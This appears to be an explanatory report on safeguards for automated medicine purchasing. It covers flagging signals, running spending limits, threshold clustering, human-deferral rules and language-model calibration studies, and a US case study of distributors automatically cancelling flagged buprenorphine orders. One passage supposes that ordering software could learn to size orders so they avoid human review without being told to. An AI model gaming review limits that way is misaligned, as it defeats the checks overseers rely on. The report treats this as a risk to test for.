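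Small purchases can need checking too. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buy most medicines from one contracted distributor, but may buy elsewhere when it has no stock. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Pharmaceutical Purchases Made Outside the Prime Vendor Contract* (2026) examined these outside purchases. Hospital staff made about 660,000 of them in a year, worth $276.7 million, or roughly $420 each, so at most about 4% can have reached $10,000. For 93% of the purchases on the open market, staff could produce no evidence that they had compared prices. One medicine cost $382 a unit on the open market and $14 under the contract. The known loss was modest, however, with the auditors estimating possible savings of about $458,000 on the 246 medicines they compared.

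Whether a buyer can undo an order depends on when they try. A manufacturer may accept a cancellation before production starts and refuse one a week later. Holding the order can also do permanent harm, because a patient who misses treatment during the wait can't get that time back.

A model may forecast demand correctly and with high confidence but still order the wrong quantity, for example by confusing boxes with vials. Models also misjudge their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compared eight language models' actual accuracy with the accuracy implied by how readily they handed decisions to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points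 on spotting toxic comments.

### Signals that point to particular errors

Better signals are based on how orders go wrong. Ordering software can calculate most of these signals from records that a hospital or agency already keeps.

| Signal | What the software compares | Error it can catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity against past use | The order with average use on days when the medicine was in stock | An extra zero, or boxes confused with vials | A real outbreak looks similar |
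| Resulting stock cover | Shelf stock, open orders and the new order with daily use | Duplicates, and stock that will expire | Fails if the record of open orders is incomplete |
| Share of supply | The order with what the supplier can deliver that month | Hoarding and inflated orders | One hospital is rarely large enough to trigger it |
| New supplier or product | The order with a verified list | Fraud, or the wrong strength of a medicine | Shortages force buyers to try new suppliers |
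| Price | The quoted price with the contract price | Overpaying, or the wrong pack size | Prices also rise in real shortages |
| Quality of the data | Days out of stock, clinics that reported, and the date of the last stock count | Stockouts or missing reports counted as low demand | Holds fall mostly on clinics with poor records |
| Gap between two forecasts | Two methods that use different data or assumptions | Random variation treated as a surge | Both can repeat an error in shared records |

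The limit for each signal has to suit the medicine. In the earlier example, an average of 16 patients a week need the medicine, and a week with 20 is only one standard deviation above average. If an average of 1,600 patients a week need it, the standard deviation is 40, and a week with 2,000 is ten standard deviations above average. Both weeks are 25% above average, but only the second is clear evidence that something has changed in patients' needs or in the records.

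Calculating how many days the hospital's stock would last with a new order included can expose a problem with an order that looks normal by itself. The duplicate order described earlier would leave the hospital with 51 days' stock, including deliveries on the way, against a target of 30. But a check that uses the ordering software's own records will miss this, because they lack the first order. The check should take open orders from another source, such as the wholesaler's confirmations.

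The same problem limits what a reviewer can learn by comparing forecasts. After the earlier 12-day stockout, a forecast based on the whole month would differ from one based only on the days with stock, and the gap would show the reviewer where to look. If both forecasts used the whole month, they would match and both be wrong. In the supermarket system described in *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), different language models each give an answer, and another model merges them into one decision. A medicine buyer should keep the separate answers, because the merged one can hide a disagreement that the reviewer needs to see. Flowr also includes in each alert the threshold or condition that triggered it, which is worth copying.

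Holding every order based on poor data could harm poorer clinics like those in Sierra Leone, whose records had the most gaps. If software held their orders until the data improved, the best-documented clinics would get their medicines first. The buyer can instead send these clinics their usual quantity right away and ask a person to check whether they need more.

### Orders that are too small or never appear

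The buyer can set low limits as well as high ones to catch orders that are too small. If the antibiotic order normally covers about 21 days and the software proposes 2 days' supply, a person should review it. In most cases the buyer should still place the small order during the review, since patients will need those vials anyway, and the reviewer can decide how much to add.

When the software fails to propose an order, there is nothing for a person to review. A product may have dropped off the ordering list, or the stock record may show 2,000 vials when the shelf is empty. A separate program has to check for missing orders. The hospital reorders the antibiotic about every 21 days and has 4 days of slack when the order is due, so an alert on day 23 would leave about 2 days to act. A drop in recorded use can give an earlier warning. If wards normally take 100 vials a day and the record shows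 none taken for two days, the shelf is probably empty, even if the stock record shows otherwise.

### Limits that add up over time

Ten orders of $9,999 would all pass a $10,000 limit, although together they cost $99,990. This can happen without anyone intending it. Software that orders every few days instead of once a month will make many small purchases by design, and software that repeats an order by mistake may never place a single order above the limit.

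A running total closes this gap. If the buyer also limits spending on a medicine to $30,000 in any 30 days, the first three orders pass and the fourth is held, because it would bring the total to $39,996. The 30-day period should move forward each day, because a total that resets on the first of the month would allow three orders on the 31st and three more the next morning. Separate limits on total spending for each supplier and each ordering system catch purchases spread across several medicines.

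Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) argue for controls of this kind on AI agents in general in *Agent-Native Applications*. Some risks appear only in a sequence of individually harmless actions, so their design tracks how much of a budget an agent has used and can call in a person when costs accumulate. Software outside the agent enforces these limits. A system that buys medicines needs the same separation, because an agent that keeps its own running total can lose count of its orders, much as the Stockholm café's agent did.

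Auditors already add up purchases after the fact. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) identified 12,144 groups of purchases made by the same employee, on the same card and the same day, that together exceeded the $10,000 limit for simple card purchases. The groups totaled over $188 million, or about $15,500 each on average. The inspector general's staff did not check whether any of these were deliberate attempts to avoid the limit, and the data covered all supplies, not just medicines. The method would also miss a purchase split across different days.

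A hospital that treats many patients will reach a fixed limit on its running total in an ordinary month, and every routine order after that will wait for review. It makes more sense to tie the limit to an approved plan. A pharmacist might agree in January that the hospital will need about 3,000 vials a month, and the software could then order freely until it exceeded the plan by, say, 25%. Counting vials instead of dollars also prevents a price rise from triggering holds when the quantity is normal.

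### Buyers who stay just below the limit

People change what they buy when a limit decides how much scrutiny a purchase gets. The largest body of evidence comes from *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), which examined public purchases of every kind in Colombia. The country's purchase limits depend on each public body's budget and are set in multiples of the minimum wage, so they change every January. The study found 49,631 more purchases just below the limit for small purchases than a smooth pattern would predict. These extra purchases made up 86% of all those within 5% below the limit. The cluster moved with the limit, which rules out a simple preference for round numbers.

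Buyers can get under a limit by splitting a purchase or lowering its estimated value. Splitting explains little of the excess that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found at the lower limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied national agencies in Colombia. They also concluded that buyers mostly lowered the value at the small-purchase limit, while splitting seemed more common at the higher limit.

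A running total catches split orders, but it does not catch a single order based on a lowered estimate. A pharmacist who needs $10,400 worth of vials could order $9,900 worth to avoid a wait, leaving patients with less than they need. The buyer can look for this by comparing the number of orders just below and just above the limit. If there are 200 orders between $9,500 and $10,000 and 40 between $10,000 and $10,500, the limit is probably changing what people order.

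Limits also have to cover later changes to an order. Among the Colombian purchases clustered below the higher limit, 46.2% rose above it after buyers enlarged the contracts. An order for 2,000 vials that grows to 3,000 after approval should go through the checks again at its new size.

Purchases of goods may be less prone to clustering below limits than other purchases. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found clustering below newly introduced limits mainly in construction and services, and less in goods, which include medicines. In the Philippines, *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) found public-works contracts budgeted just below the ceilings for local approval.

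It is less clear how much harm this does. In Colombia, purchases that buyers had kept below the higher limit attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it, and got smaller discounts. Tas (2019) found that prices below the limit were 18–28% higher at European authorities that probably manipulated their estimates. But Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm at the lower limit, and *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found that US federal contracts under closer scrutiny performed worse. The scrutiny also discouraged some purchases altogether, which would be a serious problem if the purchase were a medicine.

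The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Contract Splitting* explains that Britain's Procurement Act 2023 forbids dividing a purchase to get below a threshold. But a rule for staff doesn't stop software from doing the same, and a system that learns from how quickly past orders arrived could learn to order quantities that avoid review without being told to. None of these studies tested for this, but a hospital could check its own system by changing the review limit for a month and seeing whether order sizes change too.

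### Can a model learn when to hand over?

Instead of setting a limit for each signal, a buyer could let a model weigh them all and estimate the chance that an order is wrong. The classic answer to when it should then hand over comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine leaves a decision to a person when:

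chance that the machine is right < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $300 and an error costs $1 million, the software should act without review only when its confidence is at least 99.97%. This threshold assumes that the reviewer is always right and that waiting does no harm. The fuller review rule, which allows for reviewers' mistakes, lowered the threshold for a similar routine order to about 98.3%. The difference matters in practice because hardly any forecast could justify 99.97% confidence.

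DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the same threshold minimises cost for a language model, provided the model estimates its own accuracy correctly. Consistently overestimating or underestimating it raises the cost. In their tests, GPT-5-mini acted alone at least half the time once its accuracy reached 53%, but GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so only at 91%. A hospital that changed only its model could therefore see the number of held orders rise or fall sharply.

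Chow's rule considers only the machine. A newer approach, learning to defer, also considers what the person is likely to know. Researchers train a model on past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's decision, so it learns where people do better. It hands over when:

chance that the reviewer is right − chance that the model is right > cost of review ÷ cost of an error

Suppose the software is 90% likely to be right about each of two orders. For the first order, a shipment may be stuck at customs, and a buyer who has spoken to the supplier is 98% likely to be right. For the second, use of the medicine jumped last week, and a reviewer who has only the figures the software has is 85% likely to be right. Chow's rule treats the two orders alike because the software is equally likely to be right about both, whereas a model trained to defer when a person is more likely to be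 right would send only the first order to a person.

Getting enough examples is difficult. The hospital needs records of reviewers' decisions on many kinds of order, including ones the software would normally send by itself, and needs to find out later which decisions were right. A pharmacy with one or two reviewers and a few dozen real errors a month will collect these examples slowly. After a reviewer leaves, the model will still reflect that person's strengths.

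Recent training results are encouraging but narrow. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then scored whether they chose the option with the lower expected loss, acting or handing over to a person. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% when the researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as a handover and gave it more time to reason. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked calculations of expected loss. It made almost no mistakes, even on a film-recommendation task not included in its training.

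When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught the model how to use a reliability figure but not how to estimate its own. A hospital could supply the figure from its records, such as the share of past orders for that medicine that came within 20% of what patients later used. The tasks were also simpler than ordering. The one about demand was to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, which is a yes-or-no question, while an order can be wrong by any amount.

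### How many holds can one reviewer clear?

The buyer has to decide how sensitive to make the flag, whatever produces it. In an invented example, a hospital group sends 10,000 order lines a month, of which 50 are seriously wrong. One reviewer works 160 hours a month and spends 20 minutes on each held line, so they can review 480 a month.

| | Sensitive flag | Stricter flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines held | 80% of 50 = 40 | 70% of 50 = 35 |
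| Right lines held | 5% of 9,950 = about 498 | 2% of 9,950 = 199 |
| Total holds | about 538 | 234 |
| Holds that are real errors | 7% | 15% |
| Share of one reviewer's time | 112% | 49% |

Errors are so rare that most of the orders held by even a good flag are correct. The sensitive flag also produces about 58 more holds a month than the reviewer can clear. After six months, about 345 orders would be waiting, and a new one would wait nearly three weeks. If the buyer let the excess orders go out without review, the reviewer would see only about 36 of the 40 errors, almost the same number as with the stricter flag.

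Hiring a second reviewer would clear the queue, but the extra reviews would catch few errors. The sensitive flag adds about 304 holds to catch 5 more errors, so only 1.6% of the extra holds contain an error. That is slightly below the 1.7% at which reviewing the earlier routine order becomes worthwhile. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see and wrongly block 5% of the correct orders, switching from the stricter flag to the sensitive one raises corrections from 21 to 24 a month and wrongly blocked orders from 10 to 25.

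With the stricter flag, a simple queue formula gives the average time from hold to decision. It assumes that holds arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around 20 minutes:

average turnaround = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − holds arriving per hour) = 1 ÷ (3 − 1.46) = 0.65 hours, or about 39 minutes

The review itself takes about 20 of those minutes. Fewer than 5% of holds would take more than two hours. These are working hours, so a hold that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday unless someone is on duty.

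Holds rarely arrive so evenly. If the software runs overnight, the reviewer finds about 12 holds each morning. The average order then waits a little over two hours, and the last one waits four hours. Reviewing the orders with the least time to spare first matters more here than reviewing quickly. A national shortage could also triple monthly holds to about 700 and overwhelm the reviewer when delay is most dangerous.

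Real workloads can be heavier than this. In the VA's card programme, 26 approving officials had more accounts to oversee than the department allows. Together they were responsible for over 240,800 purchases in a year, or about 770 a month each. An official who did nothing else would have about 12 minutes per purchase. The department limits the number of accounts per official but not the number of purchases, which determines the workload. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI systems that look up information, lists excessive interruptions and approval by tired reviewers among the ways human checkpoints fail.

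The buyer also has to measure how well the flag works. Reviewers see the false alarms and can easily count them, but missed errors are harder to find. With the stricter flag, 15 wrong lines would be scattered among the 9,766 sent, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two. A quicker test is to copy last year's orders, insert known mistakes such as duplicates and misplaced zeros, and count how many the flag catches. This test covers only the mistakes that someone thought to insert, so the hospital should keep sampling real orders.

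### An example set of tiers

One reviewer shouldn't receive every held order, because investigating different signals takes different knowledge. The example below sends each problem to someone who can investigate it. Its limits are illustrative and are set for a hospital that keeps about a month's stock and waits five days for delivery. A buyer with a 180-day lead time would need much higher limits on stock cover.

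An order that meets the conditions for several tiers goes to all the reviewers at the same time, so the maximum wait is the longest of their time limits, not the sum. No reviewer may use more than half of the order's slack, even if the table allows longer, and an order with no slack needs a separate timeout rule. The duplicate antibiotic order, which would bring cover to 51 days, would go to the pharmacy buyer. The order based on a mix-up between boxes and vials would go to the chief pharmacist because it would leave the hospital with more than seven months' stock.

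| Tier | Which orders | Reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | All signals normal, and the 30-day total within the approved plan | Nobody beforehand; a pharmacy technician audits a random sample | Audit within a week |
| Quantity check | More than twice the expected quantity, over 45 days' resulting cover, or a gap of over 30% between forecasts | Pharmacy buyer | 4 working hours |
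| Clinical check | A very small or missing order for a critical medicine, a new product or strength, or more than 5 recent days out of stock | Pharmacist on duty | 2 hours, day or night |
| Supplier check | A new supplier, changed bank details, or a price over 50% above the contract | Purchasing officer, who calls the supplier on a known number | 1 working day |
| Joint approval | Over 6 months' resulting cover, over 20% of the supplier's monthly supply, or a 30-day total over 25% above plan | Chief pharmacist and finance officer | 2 working days |

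## What happened when US wholesalers cancelled flagged orders without review?

In July 2022 the three largest American medicine wholesalers set new limits on how much of certain drugs a retail pharmacy can buy. At least one also stopped having staff check the orders its software flagged. Pharmacists say the limits have cut off patients with valid prescriptions, including people who take buprenorphine for opioid addiction. Nobody appears to have published how many cancelled orders were legitimate, so most of the evidence of harm is testimony.

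### From staff review to automatic cancellation

US law restricts controlled drugs, such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants, because people can misuse them. Distributors must have a system to spot suspicious orders of these drugs and must report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include any that are unusual in size or frequency or that differ greatly from a normal pattern. The aim is to prevent diversion, in which medicines leave the legal supply for illegal sale or misuse.

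State and local governments filed thousands of lawsuits from about 2017, many of them alleging that companies had failed to control prescription opioids. The Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025) reports that McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) settled by agreeing to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and to follow new rules until about April 2032. The rules, set out in *Injunctive Relief* (2022), require a threshold for each retail pharmacy, which limits how much of a controlled drug it may buy in a given period. Distributors must report orders that they block for exceeding a threshold, and may not ship any order they report.

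AmerisourceBergen's staff used to review flagged orders and either cancel them or approve them for shipping. In *Injunctive Relief*, a page of answers for customers, the company said it would "no longer perform that review process" from 1 July 2022. Its software would cancel and report every flagged order line, and the company expected it to flag more lines than before. The rest of the order would still ship.

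People still make decisions, but mostly about pharmacies and thresholds instead of single orders. McKesson's monitoring team, for example, has about 90 people. A person can step into an order at four places, and the distributors have largely replaced one of these, approval before sending, with limits set in advance.

### How the thresholds work

The distributors don't publish their formulas, but the settlement requires their statistical models to account for factors including the pharmacy's size, its past orders or dispensing, the orders of pharmacies in similar areas, and the risk that people will divert the drug.

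In an invented example, a pharmacy buys 1,000 buprenorphine tablets a month, similar pharmacies buy 600, and the model sets the threshold at 1,200. A treatment clinic then opens next door. By the 24th, the pharmacy has bought 1,150 tablets. It then places another order for its usual 100, and the software cancels it because it would bring the monthly total to 1,250, even though the order itself is a normal size. The total would be the same whether the pharmacy was filling prescriptions from the new clinic or selling tablets illegally, so a person would have to investigate to find out which.

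A threshold can also stay too low if the model uses dispensing records, because a cancelled order reduces what the pharmacy dispenses and makes its patients' needs look smaller. A stockout has a similar effect on a hospital's forecast.

The settlement bars distributors from telling a pharmacy its thresholds, how they calculate them, or that it is close to reaching one. In Swetlitz (2023), *Secret limits to stop ‘suspicious’ Xanax and Adderall orders*, a former DEA attorney explains that the secrecy is meant to stop pharmacies from arranging orders to get around the limits. At AmerisourceBergen, a pharmacy whose order line is cancelled sees only "Rejected due to OMP" on its invoice, even though it knows most about why it placed the order. State authorities that ask for reports get a specific explanation of up to 250 characters, and "order is of unusual size" is not enough on its own under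 the settlement.

A pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold but must explain why. The distributor must review three months of the pharmacy's data, visit if necessary and record the reason for any increase. The settlement's rules for these requests set no deadline. Approval doesn't release the cancelled order, so the pharmacy has to order again. AmerisourceBergen says it will generally not consider requests from pharmacies with relatively few cancelled order lines. This reduces the number of requests, but even one cancelled line can leave a patient without medicine.

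### Measured effects on buprenorphine

Buprenorphine reduces craving and withdrawal symptoms, and WHO added it to the model list in 2005 as an alternative to methadone. *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* (Varisco, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that treatment with medicines of this type cuts the risk of death by more than half. Interrupting treatment, even for two weeks or less, raises the risk.

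The settlement's thresholds cover all controlled drugs, including buprenorphine. Buprenorphine is not among the ten drugs the settlement calls "highly diverted", but the settlement lists buprenorphine without naloxone, an ingredient added to discourage injection, as a high-risk product.

The thresholds also took effect just as the government was trying to increase use of buprenorphine. It soon dropped a special training requirement for doctors who prescribe the drug, and in 2023 the DEA and the health department asked distributors to check that their thresholds let patients get it "without undue delay". A model based on past orders would flag this intended increase as unusual until someone adjusted the model.

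There is no published count of the buprenorphine orders that the distributors have cancelled. Becker's Hospital Review's *$21B opioid settlement is ‘disrupting patient care,’ APhA CEO says* cites a New York Times report of tens of thousands of cancelled orders, but that figure covers all controlled drugs. We also don't know how many of the cancelled orders were legitimate, so we can't calculate how often the software was wrong.

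The closest measurement of patients' access comes from Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*. They surveyed 601 patients of one telemedicine practice in five states in August and September 2024. In the previous year, 31.9% had gone without buprenorphine at some point because they couldn't fill a prescription at a pharmacy. A quarter of these patients went without it for at least a week. In answer to a separate question, 165 patients reported problems filling a prescription, and some gave more than one reason:

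| Problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy needed to order the medicine | 90 |
| Insurance | 37 |
| Pharmacy hesitant about a telemedicine prescription | 32 |
| Prescriber too far away | 15 |
| Pharmacy could not order it (order limit or supplier backorder) | 15 |
| Pharmacy did not carry it | 11 |
| Pharmacy refused or was not taking new patients | 6 |

Only 15 patients, or 2.5% of those surveyed, said the pharmacy couldn't order the medicine, and some of those cases may have been ordinary supply problems. But thresholds may also explain some of the 90 cases in which the pharmacy had to order more, because a pharmacy that fears reaching its limit may keep little in stock. The survey could not separate these causes. It also covered only people already in treatment, so it missed anyone who gave up before starting.

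National trends don't clearly show what effect the cancellations had. The American Medical Association (2024) reports that prescriptions for opioid-addiction medicines levelled off at about 16 million a year and then fell by 2.4%. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), the share of first buprenorphine prescriptions that patients never collected rose from 19% in 2020 to 37% in 2024. But the patients who didn't collect them tended to have higher insurance deductibles, so cost may be part of the reason.

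Researchers could learn more by comparing retail pharmacies with hospital pharmacies, which are exempt from the thresholds. Federal shipment records cover both groups, and *An analysis of buprenorphine distribution patterns among pharmacies and hospitals* uses them for 2019 to 2023. If retail shipments grew more slowly than hospital shipments after July 2022, that would suggest the thresholds had an effect. The comparison would be imperfect, because the end of the training requirement probably affected retail pharmacies more than hospitals.

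### What pharmacists and regulators report

Varisco and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia, and distributors' limits came up in every session. A West Virginia pharmacist said a store next to a treatment clinic had reached its limit with two weeks left in the ordering period and run out. Other pharmacists had waited at least four weeks to buy controlled drugs again. Patients can't always go elsewhere, since only 39% of US retail pharmacies had buprenorphine available in 2023, according to Drug Topics (2026).

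Some pharmacists said that reaching the limit for one drug had cut them off from others, although the settlement provides for separate thresholds. Swetlitz reports that when a Salt Lake City pharmacy reached its limit for fentanyl lozenges, Cardinal began a review and stopped shipping the pharmacy any controlled drugs. The pharmacist had to turn away hundreds of patients, including people with cancer pain. These accounts do not show how common such cut-offs are.

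In September 2025 a task force of state pharmacy regulators and other pharmacy experts reached similar conclusions. According to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications*, the task force agreed that thresholds are often too low and that the process for raising them is unclear. It recommended that distributors stop automatically withholding buprenorphine orders before investigating and contacting the pharmacy. The task force based its conclusions on discussion and had no new data on cancelled orders.

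The association then asked the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) how its rules affect the thresholds. The DEA replied in a letter signed on 11 December 2025 that federal law does not set numerical limits or require distributors to set them, and that the agency has no role in choosing them. It noted that the 2022 settlement does require the three largest distributors to have thresholds. A pharmacist who thinks a threshold is wrong therefore has to persuade the distributor to change it.

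### How pharmacies avoid flags

Distributors also look for other warning signs, such as a high share of patients who pay cash. The task force and the pharmacists interviewed by Swetlitz described how some pharmacies respond:

| What the distributor checks | What some pharmacies do |
|---|---|
| Controlled drugs compared with other medicines | Make patients move all their prescriptions to the pharmacy, or order extra products that are not controlled |
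| Cash payments | Refuse cash for addiction medicines |
| Patients who live far away | Turn them away |
| Buprenorphine without naloxone | Make patients switch to the combined product |
| Total bought in a month | Buy fewer, stronger pain pills for patients to cut in half, or time a prescription for after the limit resets |

Pharmacies also try to guess their thresholds. One California pharmacist told Varisco and colleagues that controlled drugs could make up 20% of the pharmacy's prescriptions before shipments stopped. A Texas pharmacist limited prescriptions for people from out of town to keep enough stock for regular customers.

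An expert panel convened by Varisco and colleagues advised pharmacists to stop guessing their thresholds, fill valid prescriptions until they reach one, and then ask for an increase. This carries a risk for the pharmacy because, under the settlement, distributors are to consider an excessive number of unexplained suspicious orders when deciding whether to cut off a customer. Buying from a second distributor is legal, but the panel advised against it because it can attract more scrutiny.

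In Colombia, where buyers knew the purchase limits, purchases clustered just below them. American pharmacies don't know their limits, which makes it harder to buy just under them, but a cautious pharmacy may stay far below its limit and turn away patients it could have supplied. A count of cancelled orders would therefore understate the harm, because a pharmacy that turns a patient away never places the order.

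### The case for strict thresholds

More than a million Americans have died of overdoses involving opioids since 1999. The Congressional Research Service attributes the first wave of deaths to the misuse and diversion of prescription opioids. In 2007, the DEA accused AmerisourceBergen of failing to detect and report suspicious orders, and it later accused McKesson of failing to report them.

Discretion over individual orders allowed distributors to approve bad ones. According to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Patients find it hard to get drugs under opioid settlement*, before the opioid settlement a pharmacist could explain a surge in demand and still receive medicines beyond the limit. A dishonest pharmacist could offer the same explanation, and the distributor earned money by accepting it. The settlement now keeps sales staff out of decisions about thresholds and protects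 their pay when a pharmacy is cut off. Automatic cancellation goes further by removing the option to approve a flagged order.

There is a good argument for cancelling flagged orders without review when the drug is dangerous and reviewers have a reason to approve too much. But the rules on sales staff already deal with much of the conflict of interest, so independent staff could have kept reviewing flagged orders. There are no public data on how often AmerisourceBergen's reviewers released orders they should have stopped, or on how much diversion the new thresholds have prevented.

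Distributors may also now have a reason to block too many orders, because cancelling a legitimate order loses them one sale, while shipping a bad one may bring penalties. In a May 2024 letter included in Goddard's *Written Comments Received* (2025), the American Medical Association and three other professional bodies described blocking too broadly as "classic risk mitigation", though they acknowledged that they didn't know exactly how the algorithms treat buprenorphine.

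Strictness is harder to justify for buprenorphine than for most opioids. Varisco and colleagues cite research that found buprenorphine was involved in only 2% of opioid overdose deaths, and that over 97% of those deaths also involved another substance.

### What carries over to a buyer's own software

A distributor can't assume that a customer's explanation is honest, because the customer may be diverting the drugs. A hospital that checks its own software doesn't have this problem, so it has little reason to hide a limit from its pharmacists. It should show them the limit, the current total and the reason for a hold.

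The American case can't show how much harm came from ending review, because AmerisourceBergen started flagging more orders at the same time, and either change could have increased cancellations. The orders also came from retail pharmacies, so the software may have been overruling a pharmacist rather than another program.

A hospital can still work out whether to review flagged orders or cancel them automatically. With the stricter flag in the earlier example, automatic cancellation would stop 35 wrong order lines a month instead of the 21 a reviewer would correct, but it would also block 199 correct ones instead of about 10. Leaving aside delay and staff time, cancelling is better only if a wrong order does at least 13.5 times as much harm as blocking a correct one (189 ÷ 14). In the earlier routine order, it did five times as much harm, so the hospital should keep the reviewer. The ratio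 could be much higher for a drug that kills people when it is diverted.

A buyer should also raise its limits before a planned increase in use, such as when a new clinic opens, and should not let a problem with one medicine stop orders for others. It should record whether each blocked order turned out to be right.

If a distributor's software cancels a retail pharmacy's order, the pharmacy still needs the stock, so ordering software with a simple reorder rule will propose the same purchase again the next night. Each attempt could produce another suspicious-order report and make a complete cut-off more likely. The pharmacy's software should stop after the first rejection and alert a pharmacist, who can contact the distributor and help patients find the medicine elsewhere.

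## What should happen when an order cannot wait?

When an order can't wait any longer and no reviewer has answered, the software should usually order enough of the medicine to last until someone reviews the order, and hold the rest. Buyers can avoid many of these emergencies by agreeing on suppliers, prices and limits beforehand. Nobody appears to have compared these methods for automated medicine orders, so the evidence here comes from protective equipment, ventilators and emergency aid money, and the medicine examples are invented.

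### When nobody answers

A timeout rule sets what the system does with a held order if no reviewer answers in time. The best rule depends on how much longer the order can wait and whether the buyer can undo it.

| Timeout rule | Main danger | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Patients still need the medicine | Signs of fraud or the wrong product, or stock records that have changed since the software proposed the order |
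| Keep holding | The stock runs out while the order waits | Months of slack and an order the buyer can't undo |
| Send everything | A serious error goes out | Little slack, but the buyer can still cancel or would use the stock anyway |
| Send a part | The part may be too small in a real outbreak | Little slack and an order the buyer can't undo |
| Pass to another reviewer | The second person may be away too | Any order with enough slack for another attempt |

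In some designs for AI agents, an action that needs approval stays on hold until a person approves it. One example is *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a company's proposal for controlling such agents, in which the system can allow an action, deny it or ask for approval (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026). Holding an order for a critical medicine with little spare stock could cause a stockout.

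Cancelling an order has a similar effect unless someone finds the medicine elsewhere. Hallett reports that in early 2020, the company that bought supplies centrally for English hospitals had systems that tended to cancel orders when demand exceeded supply, and that it was poorly equipped to suggest other suppliers quickly. A person should therefore be alerted at once when an order for a critical medicine is cancelled.

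Passing an order to a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer is likely to be available when the first is not. If each independently misses one deadline in ten, both will miss the same deadline only one time in a hundred, but if both work office hours, nobody will answer on a Saturday night. The second reviewer also needs the authority to approve the order. In the British health department, only two officials could approve most offers of protective equipment, and a third official handled those above £100 million. They dealt with an average of four offers a day and sometimes as many as eleven.

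If a review may use at most half of an order's slack, as in the earlier tiers, the antibiotic order can wait two days. The software could alert a second pharmacist after one day and apply the timeout rule after two. An order with no slack leaves no time for either step, so the buyer needs to choose a timeout rule for it beforehand.

### Sending part of the order

A buyer can split an urgent order into tranches, which are parts released separately. Suppose a hospital uses 2,000 vials of a medicine a week, has three days' stock and can get a delivery in two days. It must order within a day to avoid running out. The software proposes 100,000 vials, nearly a year's supply, but the reviewers need 48 hours to investigate such a large order. The software orders a first tranche of 4,000 vials immediately and holds the other 96,000, so only 4% of the order goes out without review.

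| | Hold the whole order | Send 4,000 vials at once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 857 vials in stock | 857 vials in stock |
| Day 2, when the reviewers decide | 286 vials left | 286 vials left, and 4,000 arrive |
| Day 3 | Stock runs out | 4,000 vials left |
| Day 4, when the reviewed order arrives | One day without the medicine | 3,714 vials left |

The tranche has to last until the rest can arrive, even if patients need more than usual:

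smallest tranche = highest plausible daily use × (review time + lead time) − stock on hand

If use could triple to about 857 vials a day, the formula gives 857 × 4 − 857, or about 2,570 vials, so sending 4,000 leaves a margin. At that rate, the present stock lasts only one day, and the hospital will go a day without the medicine whatever it does. Holding the whole order would extend the shortage to three days.

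The tranche should also be small enough for the hospital to use even if the proposed total is wrong. Here 4,000 vials are two weeks' normal use. If the reviewers find that the software added a zero and proposed 100,000 vials instead of 10,000, they can release another 6,000 and nothing is wasted. At $10 a vial, the hospital has risked $40,000 without review instead of $1 million.

Sending part of the order immediately also makes review worthwhile for orders that would otherwise be too urgent. In the earlier emergency case, waiting for review caused a $500,000 stockout, so review was worthwhile only if the chance of a serious error was above 84%. If the partial shipment prevents the stockout and the second delivery costs an extra $500, the threshold falls to 1.8%.

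But a tranche doesn't help if the software has chosen the wrong medicine. The hospital then wastes all 4,000 vials and still runs out of the medicine it needs. The software should order a tranche automatically only when the hospital has bought that exact product from that supplier before.

The rule also has to cover what happens if nobody reviews the rest of the order. The software should order the next 4,000 vials only when stock falls back to the reorder point, and keep alerting people in the meantime. If it instead ordered another 4,000 every 48 hours, it would have ordered all 100,000 after 48 days without review.

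### When the supplier will not split the order

Many suppliers set a minimum order. If the minimum is 10,000 vials, the hospital has to order five weeks' supply without review, which is still reasonable for a medicine that keeps for two years. With a minimum of 50,000 vials, the hospital would have to place half the order without review.

The hospital could then buy a small amount elsewhere, even at a much higher price. Suppose a local wholesaler sells 1,000 vials at $20 each, twice the usual price. The hospital pays an extra $10,000 but gains three and a half days, which is enough to review the large order properly. It might instead borrow the vials from another hospital.

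Some suppliers may accept one contract with two delivery dates and let the hospital cancel the second delivery until the review ends. The hospital then keeps its place in the queue while the supplier still has the prospect of a large sale. This is harder to arrange in a shortage. In early 2020, according to Hallett, sellers of protective equipment could demand payment in advance and other favourable terms. If a supplier will only sell the full order, the hospital needs a reviewer on call who can check the main facts within hours.

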